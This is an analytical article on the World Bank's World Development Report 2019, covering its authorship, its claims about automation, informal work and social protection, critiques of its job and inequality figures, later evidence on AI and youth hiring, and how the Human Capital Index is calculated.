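# The World Bank's World Development Report 2019, "The Changing Nature of Work": arguments and findings

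## What is the World Development Report 2019, and what does it argue?

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2019: The Changing Nature of Work*, published in October 2018, is a book-length study of how automation and digital technology are affecting jobs, especially in developing countries, and how governments should respond. It argues that the common fear of machines putting people out of work is mostly mistaken. The report's larger concerns are that most workers in poorer countries have neither a contract nor insurance, and that many children there are growing up without the health and schooling that later jobs will demand.

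The World Bank, a Washington-based lender to developing countries, has published the World Development Report as its annual flagship report since 1978. Each report covers one subject. The Bank's *WDR Reports* page lists *Jobs* (2013) and *Digital Dividends* (2016), which is about the internet, and the report just before this one was about education. The University of Southern California Libraries describe the series as one of the main channels for the Bank's policy advice.

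According to a notice at the front, the World Development Report 2019 is a product of World Bank staff, with outside contributions, and its findings need not reflect the views of the Bank, its Board of Executive Directors or the governments they represent. The Bank does not guarantee the data either. The proposals are therefore those of a team of economists, and no member government has endorsed them. They did have the support of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, who wrote the foreword and used it to tell heads of state and finance ministers to make investment in people a priority.

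The choice of subject dates to 2017, according to the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). Many institutions were already working on it by then. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, had created a commission on the future of work and planned to devote its 2019 centenary conference to the theme, as the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank, noted in *Pro-business agenda drives World Bank's report on the future of work* (2018). Most research at the time predicted huge job losses and worsening inequality unless governments stepped in. Kim also had a personal interest in the subject. The World Bank's *Shaping the Global Development Agenda* recounts an hour-long public conversation in which he and Paul Romer, then the Bank's new chief economist, discussed what automation might do to jobs. When the report came out, Kim said in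 the World Bank's *Jobs of the future require more investment in people* (2018) that he cared about the subject because nobody knows what jobs today's primary-school children will compete for, as many of those jobs do not exist yet.

### Authors, drafts and launch

Romer was the report's first director. He was known for his work on how the spread of knowledge raises output, and the World Bank (2016) hired him to lead its research. In January 2018 he suggested that a colleague might have manipulated *Doing Business*, the Bank's ranking of countries by their business conditions, to Chile's disadvantage. He backtracked a week later, according to Bloomberg's *Romer Out as World Bank Chief Economist After Rocky Stint*. Kim then told staff in a note that Romer was leaving immediately, as The Fiscal Times reported on 24 January in *World Bank economist Paul Romer quits after Chile comments* (2018).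 Kim also recalled in the note their good discussions about the future of work.

Simeon Djankov, who took over the report, had been the founding director of that same ranking. He worked at the Bank from 1995 to 2009, then served as Bulgaria's finance minister until 2013. He also co-wrote "The Regulation of Entry" (2002), a much-cited comparison of what it takes to start a firm legally in different countries. Federica Saliola, who led the team with him, was an economist at the Bank who had also studied regulation. She and Raian Divanbeigi wrote a 2017 working paper on the rules that hold back farm productivity. A core team of thirteen worked under Djankov and Saliola. Shantayanan Devarajan was acting chief economist from the day Romer left until late November 2018, according to the dates in Wikipedia's *Shanta Devarajan*. The team thanks him for his guidance, along with Romer and Michal Rutkowski,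 the Bank's senior director for social protection and jobs.

Kim's influence on the content went beyond the foreword. An endnote in the 20 April working draft of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2019* (2018) credits a whole chapter, evidently the one on human capital, to a 2018 text by Kim. That summer he published an essay, "The Human Capital Gap", in *Foreign Affairs*.

The team was the first to write a World Development Report in public. It put a 140-page working draft online in late March and replaced it with a new version every Friday. In *The World Bank’s flagship report this year*, a post on an Oxfam blog, Green (2018) complained that anything written about the draft was immediately out of date. Djankov and Saliola called the process a "unique collaborative experiment" in the World Bank's *Divining the future of work* (2018), posted in May, when the draft had been downloaded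 some 20,000 times. By the launch, Djankov counted 370,000 downloads, a record for a Bank report, in the World Bank's *The World Development Report 2019, The Changing Nature of Work*. Kim's foreword gives the figure as more than 400,000, after over seven months of weekly drafts and thousands of comments.

The text changed between April and the final version. In April the report called rising income inequality in some developing countries the "bigger concern", citing Togo, Cameroon and Hungary. The final version says that inequality fell or held steady in 37 of 41 emerging economies between 2007 and 2015, and it discusses the rise mainly as a perception fed by social media. The chapter on firms moved from fifth place to second. An early April draft had, by Green's count, five upbeat pages on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual without conditions or a means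 test. The final overview calls the idea untested and too expensive for emerging economies. Both the April text and the final version call the threat to jobs from technology "exaggerated".

The Bank launched the report on 12 October 2018 at its annual meetings in Bali. Trade unions and charities had been attacking the drafts since the spring, mostly over labour law, and they repeated their criticism in Bali (Edwards 2018, *Civil society slams flagship World Bank report on the future of work*, Devex).

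### Technology, firms and skills

The World Development Report 2019 accepts that some advanced and middle-income economies are losing manufacturing jobs as machines take over routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough to program. But firms also use technology to invent products and whole sectors, which need workers. A summary of the report on VoxEU, a site where economists present research, describes a contest between automation and innovation, in which whether new tasks make up for the old ones depends on the pace of innovation. Because the two forces pull in opposite directions, the authors consider numerical forecasts of job losses "basically useless". They do not expect total employment to fall much, citing evidence that includes the growth of industrial jobs in East Asia.

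In an interview with Khosla (2018), Djankov said that his team had expected its data to confirm four beliefs, and that the data confirmed none of them. The beliefs were that firms now adopt technology much faster than before, that robots will therefore leave people without work, that income inequality is rising in most places, and that the gig economy, meaning short-term engagements of independent workers, already employs a large share of the workforce in rich countries. He saw the first three as connected, because mass unemployment would require unusually fast adoption of technology. Without that, joblessness should not climb faster than in the past, and inequality should not change dramatically either.

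Kim and report authors Djankov and Saliola differ slightly on the pace of change. Kim writes in the foreword that the pace of innovation "continues to accelerate", and he said at the launch that work was changing rapidly. Djankov and Saliola had written in May that technological change was slower than people believed. Djankov told Khosla that what had changed was how heavily new technology affected particular sectors.

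Firms are changing along with tasks. The report discusses platform firms at length. These are companies, such as Alibaba, that earn money by connecting buyers, sellers or workers online. A platform can grow very large with few employees and little property, and anyone with a broadband connection can trade on it, including people far from industrial areas.

"The Changing Nature of Work" argues that if machines do the routine part of a job, employers will pay for the skills needed for the rest. It emphasizes advanced cognitive skills, such as solving complex problems, sociobehavioural skills, such as teamwork, and combinations of skills that help a person adapt when a job changes. It reports that since 2001, occupations heavy in non-routine cognitive and sociobehavioural skills have grown from 33 to 41 percent of employment in advanced economies, and from 19 to 23 percent in emerging ones.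 Existing occupations are also coming to require different skills.

### Informal work

In most of the countries that the Bank lends to, however, the typical worker has little contact with robots and works informally, without a contract, social security or the protection of labour law. "The Changing Nature of Work" calls informality, and the lack of protection that comes with it, "the most pressing concern for emerging economies".

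For their statistics they count a person as informal who has no contract, no social security and no health insurance, and who does not belong to a trade union. Read literally, this is a strict test, since a worker has to lack all four. Even so, about two-thirds of the labour force in emerging economies falls under it. The authors applied the definition to household and labour force surveys from 68 low- and middle-income countries, and the share drops as countries get richer, though with a very wide spread:

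| Country group | Average share of informal workers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 81 percent | Nepal 98, Ethiopia 36 |
| Lower middle income | 68 percent | Côte d'Ivoire 91, Kosovo 40 |
| Upper middle income | 46 percent | Paraguay 71, Bulgaria 19 |

The World Development Report 2019 estimates that two billion people worldwide work in the informal economy. Their wages and productivity are well below those of formal workers, and those who have employers tend to work for small firms with poor access to technology. This also matters for the report's argument about machines, because workers without access to modern equipment gain little from it.

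The World Development Report 2019 stresses how little these shares have changed. Informality in Peru has stayed at about 75 percent for thirty years, despite all the attention the problem has received there. In Sub-Saharan Africa it averaged about 75 percent from 2000 to 2016, and in South Asia it rose from an average of 50 percent in the 2000s to 60 percent in 2010–16. India is the most striking case. According to the April draft, its informal sector remained at around 91 percent despite fast economic growth. Informality also persisted across 103 emerging economies, even though simpler business rules made starting a company quicker and cheaper after 2005.

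An informal worker who falls ill or loses a job usually has nothing to fall back on. Eight in ten people in developing countries receive no social assistance, meaning support paid from general taxes, such as cash transfers to poor families. Social insurance, meaning pensions and cover for illness, disability or unemployment, hardly exists in low-income countries. It is usually financed by contributions from wages, so it depends on workers having an employer, a steady wage and a fixed retirement age. The World Development Report 2019 calls that model "largely aspirational" where informal work is the norm. The model still covers most people in rich countries, but the report expects it to fit less well as more of them work outside standard contracts. Although the report is about technology, it spends much of its length on welfare systems because new kinds of work in rich countries are opening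 a gap in protection that poor countries have always had.

### What the authors want governments to do

The World Development Report 2019 recommends first building human capital, the knowledge, skills and health that people accumulate and that make them productive. The report calls this a "no-regrets policy" because human capital is useful however technology develops, and it recommends that spending start in early childhood. It also introduces the Human Capital Index, the Bank's estimate of how productive a child born today will be as a worker, compared with a child who has complete education and full health.

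The second is to protect people whether or not they have an employer. "The Changing Nature of Work" treats creating formal jobs as the best policy, in line with the ILO's agenda, but argues that protection should not wait for those jobs. It proposes a guaranteed social minimum, which is support that does not depend on having a job, with strengthened social insurance on top. Coverage would grow through "progressive universalism", which means extending it towards everyone while reaching the poorest first. Unions objected most to the report's argument that, once the state carries more of the risk, some countries could loosen their labour regulation (the legal rules on matters such as hiring, dismissal and minimum wages) so that people move more easily between jobs.

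The authors estimate that investing in human capital, basic social protection and opportunities for young people would cost 6 to 8 percent of gross domestic product. Low-income countries collect only half as large a share of their output in taxes as high-income countries do. The authors would raise the revenue mainly through better tax administration and fewer exemptions from value added tax, with additional revenue from taxes on property, carbon, sugar and tobacco. They also want multinational companies to pay more tax. Platform firms have few physical assets, so they can easily book their profits in countries that barely tax them. Djankov told Khosla that the elements of a new social contract were known in principle, but a way to finance them was missing.

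## Are robots and platforms destroying jobs?

The World Bank argues that machines are not causing mass unemployment, and it relies mostly on records of past employment. These records support the fairly modest conclusion that, until about 2017, automation had moved work between sectors and countries without reducing the total by much. They are weaker evidence about the future, and the most striking number in the argument appears to be a mistake.

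### Industrial jobs since 1991

If robots were wiping out factory work across the world, industry's share of employment ought to be falling nearly everywhere. It fell in many rich countries. Portugal, Singapore and Spain are among those where the share has dropped by 10 percent or more since 1991. Elsewhere it held steady or rose, according to the World Bank:

| Where | Industry's share in 1991 | Industry's share in 2017 |
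|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | about 10 percent | about 10 percent |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 16 percent | 19 percent |
| Upper-middle-income countries | about 23 percent | about 23 percent |
| Vietnam | 9 percent | 25 percent |
| Laos | 3 percent | 10 percent |

The World Development Report 2019 argues that job gains in East Asia have more than made up for job losses in advanced economies. It attributes this to cheaper communications, which let emerging economies export labour-intensive goods, and to rising incomes, which lead people to buy more industrial products.

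These figures don't isolate the effect of machines. Industry's steady 10 percent share of employment in countries with hardly any robots is weak evidence about robots. Industry in these statistics also includes construction and mining, so a building boom can hide a loss of factory jobs. In a global total, a new job in Vietnam offsets one lost in Spain. To measure technology's effect, economists have to compare places or industries more exposed to it with those less exposed.

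### Did technology create 23 million jobs in Europe?

According to the VoxEU summary of the World Development Report 2019, technology that replaces routine work created more than 23 million jobs across Europe from 1999 to 2016. The source given is a 2016 paper by the economists Terry Gregory, Anna Salomons and Ulrich Zierahn.

The paper's data stop in 2010, however. In a revised version, *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019) give 23 million as the total growth of employment in the countries they studied, whatever the cause. In 2016 they had attributed about half of that growth, more than 11 million jobs, to technology. The Bank's team seems to have mistaken total job growth for the part due to technology, and perhaps the paper's date for the end of the period studied. In 2019 the economists put technology's effect much lower, at a net gain of 5.0 million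 jobs in labour demand, or 1.8 million in actual employment.

The researchers scored occupations by how routine their tasks are, with clerks at the top and professionals at the bottom, and tracked employment in 238 regions of 27 countries. They used this data to estimate how strongly firms and customers respond when machines for routine tasks get cheaper. In their model, firms that sell beyond their own region replace some workers with machines. Their costs and prices then fall, so they sell more and need more workers. The extra sales also raise incomes, and people spend part of that money on local services, which then hire more workers.

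| Effect on jobs in Europe, 1999–2010 | Labour demand | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace routine workers | −4.6 million | −1.6 million |
| Cheaper products sell better | +4.0 million | +1.4 million |
| Extra income is spent locally | +5.6 million | +2.0 million |
| Net | +5.0 million | +1.8 million |

The labour demand column assumes that employers can find as many workers as they want at the going wage. The employment column assumes, more realistically, that employers have to raise wages to attract more workers, with a 10 percent rise bringing in about 5 percent more labour. Gregory and colleagues put the 90 percent confidence interval for the net employment effect at roughly 0.4 to 3.0 million jobs.

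The Bank is therefore right that the net effect on jobs is positive, but its estimate of the size does not hold up. The sectors that automate lose slightly more jobs than they gain, and all the net growth comes from local services. The effect also depends on who receives the gains. Counting only the extra spending out of wages, and leaving out profits and other non-wage income, halves the estimated gain in labour demand. The published version by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage (2022) also finds net job growth that depends on how the gains are distributed.

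### Robots in German factories

Germany is a harder test of whether robots destroy jobs, because by 2014 it had 7.6 industrial robots per thousand workers, against 1.6 in the United States, and about a quarter of its employment was still in manufacturing. The Bank cites *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), which found that robots had no substantial net effect on employment there.

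The study covers 1994 to 2014 and compares local labour markets whose industries installed many robots with those whose industries installed few. Because something peculiar to Germany might have driven both robot purchases and employment, it also uses the spread of robots in the same industries abroad to predict German industries' exposure to robots. It then follows the careers of roughly a million workers.

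Dauth and colleagues found that each additional robot in Germany meant two fewer manufacturing jobs. The losses came to about 275,000 jobs over the period, or 23 percent of the total decline in German manufacturing employment, but new service jobs fully offset them. For the United States, they cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo implying that one more robot reduces total employment by three to six jobs. Germany may have benefited from its mix of industries, since it also makes and exports robots.

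The work histories showed that, surprisingly, people already employed in industries with many robots became more likely to keep their jobs, often in the same workplace. Manufacturing employment shrank because firms created fewer new jobs for young people. Managers and scientists gained, but skilled machine operators earned less than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they or their unions accepted lower pay in exchange for staying on. Productivity rose but average wages did not, so labour's share of income fell.

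It is unsettled whether the harm falls mainly on young workers. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) found no employment losses in any age group at German production units that adopted robots. Young workers gained the most from the new tasks. The two results could both be true if plants that adopt robots grow at the expense of competitors, which then hire less. A comparison of whole industries and regions includes that drop in hiring, while a study of adopting plants does not.

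### Why the authors distrust forecasts

Much of the fear that the Bank's team set out to calm comes from an estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47 percent of American workers are in jobs at high risk of automation. With machine-learning specialists, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used an algorithm to score the rest by their resemblance to those 70. Other researchers have applied such scores to countries where a job with the same title may involve quite different work.

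Estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation vary widely with the method. For Bolivia, the World Development Report 2019 gives a range of 2 to 41 percent. Dauth and colleagues note that economists who allowed for differences in tasks within the same occupation put only 9 percent of jobs at risk. They also point out that the Bank's 2016 flagship report had reached a conclusion similar to Frey and Osborne's, so the 2019 team was in effect rejecting the Bank's earlier position.

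A job that a machine could do will not necessarily disappear. Frey and Osborne estimated what is technically feasible. Whether a firm buys the machine depends on wages, prices and customers, and the European studies show that jobs created elsewhere can outnumber the jobs lost.

These are good reasons for the report to call the forecasts "basically useless". It is less clear that it can also call the threat "exaggerated", because if nobody can put a number on future job losses, nobody can know that the number is small. The report could say that the alarming forecasters exaggerate in the sense that they claim more than their methods can support. But the overview also appeals to history, which it says has "repeatedly taught this lesson". That appeal is itself a forecast, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. The labour scholars Anner, Pons-Vignon and Rani (2019) object to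 this assumption in their critique, *For a Future of Work with Dignity*.

### Glaeser's model and the factories that may never come

The report's theory is less reassuring than its headline, because nothing in it guarantees that innovation will outpace automation. The first chapter sets out the theory using a model by the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser, which orders the sectors of an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest. As machines get cheaper, they take over sectors from the easy end, while inventors add products and tasks that need people at the hard end.

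Automation can also keep factories from moving to developing countries. A firm with high labour costs at home can automate or move production to a low-wage country, but it will move only while workers there are cheap compared with machines. Low wages brought factories to much of East Asia, but firms will have no reason to move on to the next poor region if machines become cheap enough first. In presenting his model, Glaeser therefore warns that Africa may never industrialise.

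A claim based on counting lost jobs does not easily account for jobs that were never created. If a factory never opens in Africa, no existing job there is destroyed, so statistics on industrial employment would not show the missing jobs. The same applies, on a smaller scale, to the vacancies in Germany that firms never advertised to school leavers.

The report's example of production moving back to rich countries was soon reversed. It cites the "speed factories" that Adidas opened in Ansbach, Germany, and in Atlanta to make shoes with robots and 3D printing, eliminating more than 1,000 jobs in Vietnam. In November 2019, a year after the report came out, Adidas announced that it would close both plants and use the technology at suppliers in Asia instead. One company's decision does not refute Glaeser, but it suggests that machines were further from undercutting Asian labour than they seemed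 in 2018.

### Platforms and gig work

The overview of "The Changing Nature of Work" compares IKEA with Alibaba to show how quickly platform firms grow. IKEA, founded in 1943, waited almost 30 years before expanding within Europe, and after more than seven decades it had annual sales of $42 billion. Alibaba had annual sales of $700 billion within 15 years, and more than 9 million merchants. The contrast is real, but these figures exaggerate it. A chart in the same overview labels Alibaba's figure as gross merchandise volume, which is the value of everything merchants sell through the site, whereas IKEA's figure is its own revenue.

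Those merchants are also the main reason "The Changing Nature of Work" describes platforms as a source of work. The best-known example is the "Taobao Villages", rural Chinese communities where many households run shops on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace.

"The Changing Nature of Work" argues that very large firms raise production and employment and connect small businesses to bigger markets, but that competition law has not caught up with network effects, which make a platform more useful as more people join it. Anner and colleagues accuse the report of ignoring how technology helps big firms build monopoly power. That is too harsh, given the report's passages on competition law, but the overview treats market power as a problem for regulators and does not examine its effect on wages.

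The report is dismissive of the gig economy. The VoxEU summary puts the number of freelancers worldwide at about 84 million, less than 3 percent of a labour force of 3.5 billion, and estimates that under 0.5 percent of active workers do gig work. It puts the number of freelancers in the United States at 57.3 million, more than two-thirds of whom also hold a traditional job. Other countries probably missed most of their freelancers, since these figures would otherwise mean that two-thirds of the world's freelancers are American.

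Even in 2019 there were much higher estimates. Anner and colleagues cite a range of 1 to 10 percent of adults in the European Union. The Bank later revised its view, and *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated that between 154 and 435 million people do gig work online, or 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the global labour force. Part of the gap comes from definitions, as the later count includes people who only do occasional tasks for extra money. Still, half a percent of the labour force is about 17 million people, and even the low end of the new range is nine times that.

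The number of people doing this work is also a poor measure of how good the work is. People who do small paid tasks on platforms spend on average a third of their time looking for tasks or doing other unpaid work, according to research that Anner and colleagues cite, and many work long and unsocial hours. More broadly, the critics complain that the Bank's team counted jobs and assumed the new ones would be better.

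### Is inequality rising?

The figures on inequality show the same disagreement. Of the 41 emerging economies in the Bank's comparison of 2007 with 2015, only Armenia, Bulgaria, Cameroon and Turkey became more unequal. The Bank measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, a single number for how unevenly income is spread across a population, usually calculated from household surveys.

Surveys tend to miss the very rich, so Anner and colleagues prefer the World Inequality Database, which also draws on tax records and gives different results. In India, the top tenth's share of national income rose from 45.5 percent in 2005 to 56.1 percent in 2015. In China, the top tenth's share of wealth rose from 40.8 percent in 1995 to 67.4 percent in 2015.

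Critics objected most to the claims about Russia. The Bank's team reports that the top tenth's share of income there fell from 52 percent in 2008 to 46 percent in 2015, and links this to the growth of small firms. But 2008 was the peak, and Anner and colleagues point out that if the comparison had started in 2005, the fall would have been from 47 to 46 percent. Much of the drop came in 2008–09, when the economy collapsed and the rich lost the most. *The World Bank’s Deregulation Guide Goes Down in Flames* adds that the price of oil fell by 58 percent in real terms between 2008 and 2015, which shrank the fortunes of Russia's oligarchs. The critics have the stronger argument. The claim about the 41 countries may well be correct for the Gini coefficient over those eight years, but it cannot show that people who worry about inequality are imagining it. The ITUC remarked that those people included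 Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund.

But neither side's figures isolate the effect of technology. Anner and colleagues attribute Brazil's stable inequality to cash transfers, higher minimum wages and strong unions. They also report that labour's share of national income has risen since 2005 in some countries, including France, Norway and Sweden, and fallen in others, including Greece, Mexico and the United States.

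The German robot study is more useful here because it exposes a gap in the Bank's reasoning. Djankov had argued that inequality should not change dramatically without mass unemployment. In Germany, robots did not change total employment, but they held down machine operators' pay while profits grew, so income can shift from workers to owners even when employment is steady.

### What has happened since 2018

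The Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025), on East Asia and the Pacific, estimates that between 2018 and 2022 robots helped to create jobs for about 2 million skilled formal workers in five Southeast Asian countries and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled ones. On balance, this supports the Bank's 2018 position, in the region where it was always strongest. But the new jobs went to different workers from those displaced, some of whom will have ended up in informal work.

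Generative AI reaches office work that the routine-task studies treated as relatively safe, but so far it has not produced mass unemployment either. The signs of trouble are among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that in the United States employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

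This looks much like German manufacturing, where firms kept their existing workers and hired fewer beginners, but it may have other causes. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young Canadians were also having a harder time getting hired in jobs that AI barely affects.

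## Why does the report put human capital first, and how does its index work?

The World Development Report 2019 puts human capital first because Djankov, Saliola and their colleagues expected machines to take over routine tasks, leaving people the work that requires complex reasoning or dealing with others. AI has since weakened the assumption about complex reasoning, but most of the case for investing in small children still holds because good health and basic schooling are useful whatever employers want. The Bank built the Human Capital Index to press governments to act. The index summarises survival and schooling reasonably well but leaves out the social skills that the report emphasises.

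### Which skills do machines leave to people?

The World Bank bases the premise mainly on the growth since 2001, in both emerging and advanced economies, of occupations that rely heavily on advanced cognitive and social skills. Pay differences also support it. In Vietnam, workers who can do non-routine analytical tasks earn about a quarter more than those who cannot. But more than three-quarters of workers in emerging economies are still in other occupations, and the figures do not separate the effect of technology from other causes, such as rising incomes, which lead countries to hire more teachers and nurses.

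The report includes a counterexample. Rita Almeida, Ana Fernandes and Mariana Viollaz (2017) studied how adopting complex software for managing clients, production or the whole business affected Chilean firms from 2007 to 2013. Employment moved from skilled workers to administrative staff and unskilled production workers, so the firms had more routine and manual work and less abstract work. The effect was concentrated in sectors with less educated workforces. Apparently the software did part of the skilled employees' work.

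AI now does this on a much larger scale. At the 2025 ICPC, the top university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Mathematicians with some of the most advanced cognitive skills had been working on the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it in October 2026, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

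AI has been slower to automate open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

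So the premise fails for many hard problems whose answers people can check. It has held up better for judging what a result is worth, and these tests provide little evidence about teamwork or care. The Bank's claim that investing in human capital is a "no-regrets policy" is still convincing for nutrition, health and literacy, which are worth having even if they stop raising wages. It is less convincing for advanced technical training, because its value depends on what employers will still pay people to do.

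### The case for starting early

The Bank wants spending to start in early childhood because skills build on earlier skills. A child who cannot follow a story at five gets less out of the first years of school, and what she misses there makes later lessons harder. Early spending also earns returns over more working years.

The Bank puts the return on good early childhood programmes at $6 to $17 per dollar spent. That range closely matches the results of a simulation by Patrice Engle and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2011. It estimated that raising preschool enrolment in low- and middle-income countries would yield benefits worth 6.4 to 17.6 times the cost, depending on how many children enrolled and how heavily future earnings were discounted. If that is the source, the Bank's range is a projection, not a return observed in a national programme.

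The best evidence of measured effects in a developing country comes from Kingston, Jamaica. In 1986–87 Sally Grantham-McGregor and colleagues recruited 129 stunted children aged 9 to 24 months from poor neighbourhoods. Stunted children are very short for their age, more than two standard deviations below the median height of healthy children, usually after long undernourishment or repeated illness. The researchers randomly assigned the children to receive a weekly supply of milk formula, weekly play sessions at home, both, or neither. The sessions continued for two years, and in them community health workers showed mothers how to play and talk with their child.

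Some twenty years later, Paul Gertler and colleagues traced 105 of the children, publishing the results in *Science* in 2014. Those who had received the play sessions earned 25 percent more than those who had not, enough to catch up with a comparison group who had never been stunted. The formula on its own had no lasting effect on earnings. In 2021 Gertler's team reported that by age 31 the difference had grown to 37 percent in earnings and 43 percent in hourly wages. This is encouraging because the gains from such programmes often fade, but by then the team could find only about three-quarters of an already small sample.

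The Perry Preschool study in Ypsilanti, Michigan, is older and about the same size. Between 1962 and 1967 its organisers divided 123 poor Black children with low IQ scores into a group of 58 who attended the preschool and a control group of 65. At ages three and four, the preschool group had class for two and a half hours each weekday, and a teacher visited each home weekly. Their advantage in IQ faded within a few years, but at 40 they earned more than the control group and had fewer arrests. This suggests that the programme worked through behaviour and character, which supports the Bank's emphasis on social skills.

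After the random assignment, the organisers moved some children between groups, for instance when a mother had a job. James Heckman and colleagues corrected for this in 2010 and estimated a return to society of 7 to 10 percent a year. Heckman and Ganesh Karapakula followed the participants into their mid-fifties and reported in 2019 that the participants' children had also done better, with fewer suspensions from school.

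Researchers ran both programmes closely and on a small scale, and governments may not be able to copy them. World Development Report 2019 also describes two failures. Preschools in poor parts of Nairobi taught academic lessons to children aged three to six and even set them exams, which did not suit their age. In Peru, the national Wawa Wasi programme provided safe day care and meals but did not improve children's language or motor skills, because the carers had too little training.

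### How the index works

Politicians have little reason to spend on toddlers, who will not earn anything for two decades. The Bank created the index partly to change that, by giving each government a score that it could compare with its neighbours'. In *Methodology for a World Bank Human Capital Index* (2018), Aart Kraay, an economist at the Bank, gives the formula:

HCI = S × exp(0.08 × (Q − 14)) × exp((0.65 × (A − 1) + 0.35 × (N − 1)) / 2)

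S is the chance that a newborn survives to age five. Q is the number of years of school a child can expect by age 18, adjusted for how much pupils learn, and 14 is the maximum. A is the share of 15-year-olds who will live to 60, and N is the share of children under five who are not stunted. In a country where every child survives, finishes 14 years of excellent schooling and grows up healthy, all three factors equal 1, so the index also equals 1.

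The formula uses the exponential function, exp, because economists usually find that each year of schooling raises wages by a percentage. The coefficient of 0.08 means that each additional year of good schooling adds about 8 percent, which is a rough worldwide average, though the return varies between countries. If the return were 12 percent, the lower-scoring country in the table below would drop from 0.43 to about 0.31.

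Kraay derives the health coefficients from height, which reflects health in childhood. Each extra centimetre is associated with about 3.4 percent higher earnings. Raising adult survival from 0 to 1 would correspond to 19.2 centimetres, which gives a coefficient of 0.65 (0.034 × 19.2). The figure for stunting is 10.2 centimetres, which gives 0.35. He averages the two effects because both measures reflect the same underlying health, and adding them would count it twice.

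To adjust schooling for quality, Kraay multiplies the expected years by the average test score divided by 625, the mark for advanced pupils on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Gatti and Kraay, in *The Human Capital Project*, the Bank's 2018 booklet on the index, work through typical countries at different points in the ranking:

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
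| Survival to age five | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Expected years of school | 9.5 | 13.1 |
| Average test score | 375 | 503 |
| Quality-adjusted years | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Education factor | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Health factor | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Human Capital Index | 0.43 | 0.72 |

In the lower-scoring country, a child can expect 9.5 years of school, which are equivalent to 5.7 years of good school (9.5 × 375/625). The education factor is exp(0.08 × (5.7 − 14)), or 0.51, and the index is 0.95 × 0.51 × 0.88 = 0.43. A child born there will be 43 percent as productive as she could have been.

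Most of the loss comes from education, and poor teaching accounts for more of it than missing years of school. The index would rise to 0.53 if every child in that country stayed in school for 14 years at the present quality, and to 0.58 if the children stayed for 9.5 years but learned as much as the best pupils.

The 2018 ranking covered 157 economies, from Singapore at 0.88 to Chad at 0.29. Money does not fully explain the differences. When it launched the index, the World Bank (2018) noted that Vietnam had scored above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on the PISA school tests, and that Malawi had cut its stunting rate by nearly 20 percentage points in under two decades.

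### Does a higher score mean faster growth?

Kraay links the index to growth by assuming that output per worker rises in proportion to workers' productivity, as long as investment in machines and buildings keeps up. The full effect takes about 50 years because today's children must first replace everyone now at work.

The World Bank claims in the overview that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the index would add 1.4 percent a year to growth for 50 years. Its own scores imply a smaller gain. Going from 0.43 to 0.72 raises income by 67 percent, or about 1.0 percent a year over 50 years. Growth of 1.4 percent a year would double income over that period, which is the gain from raising a score from 0.5 to 1. The World Bank probably applied the figure for a doubling to the wrong comparison.

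Even 1.0 percent a year would be a large gain, but it is uncertain how much of it a country would get. In 2018 the Bank's team attributed 10 to 30 percent of the differences in income per person between countries to human capital. The World Bank's *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026), a brief on the revised index, puts the share at "up to two-thirds". The estimate depends heavily on how economists account for the quality of schooling and what people learn at work. The formula also assumes that a year of school will be worth 8 percent to a child who starts work in the 2040s, and AI makes that return harder to predict.

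### Criticisms and the Bank's replies

The test scores matter a great deal in the formula but are its weakest data. Countries take different tests, some of them rarely, and the Bank converts the results to a common scale using countries that have taken more than one. In *Mind the Learning Gap*, Liu therefore urged caution in using and interpreting the education scores. India's finance ministry rejected the country's score of 0.44 in October 2018, complaining that the Bank had judged Indian schools by 2009 PISA tests in just two states, Himachal Pradesh and Tamil Nadu.

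The Bank did not dispute that the data were limited. It published a range of uncertainty with the scores, and Gatti and Kraay warned that even records of births and deaths were inadequate. The Bank hoped an imperfect ranking would push governments to collect better figures, and it set up a programme to help them do so. This is a fair defence of publishing the index, but it does not justify reading much into a difference of a few hundredths between two countries' scores.

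The index also contains no measure of teamwork, self-control or any other social skill, and its only measure of early development is stunting. In the Jamaican trial, the play sessions raised earnings by 25 percent but did not make the children taller, so they would have improved a country's score only to the extent that the children later stayed in school longer or did better on tests. The Bank says that too few countries have comparable data on social skills. That is true, but it means governments can raise their score while neglecting half of what the report recommends.

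Other critics dislike measuring people by their future output. In the formula, a child's death counts only as lost production. Raising survival to age five from 95 to 100 percent saves five children in every hundred and increases the index by about 5 percent, the same increase as from roughly eight more months of good schooling for every child. Kraay replies that the index does not measure welfare or try to capture the intrinsic value of health and education.

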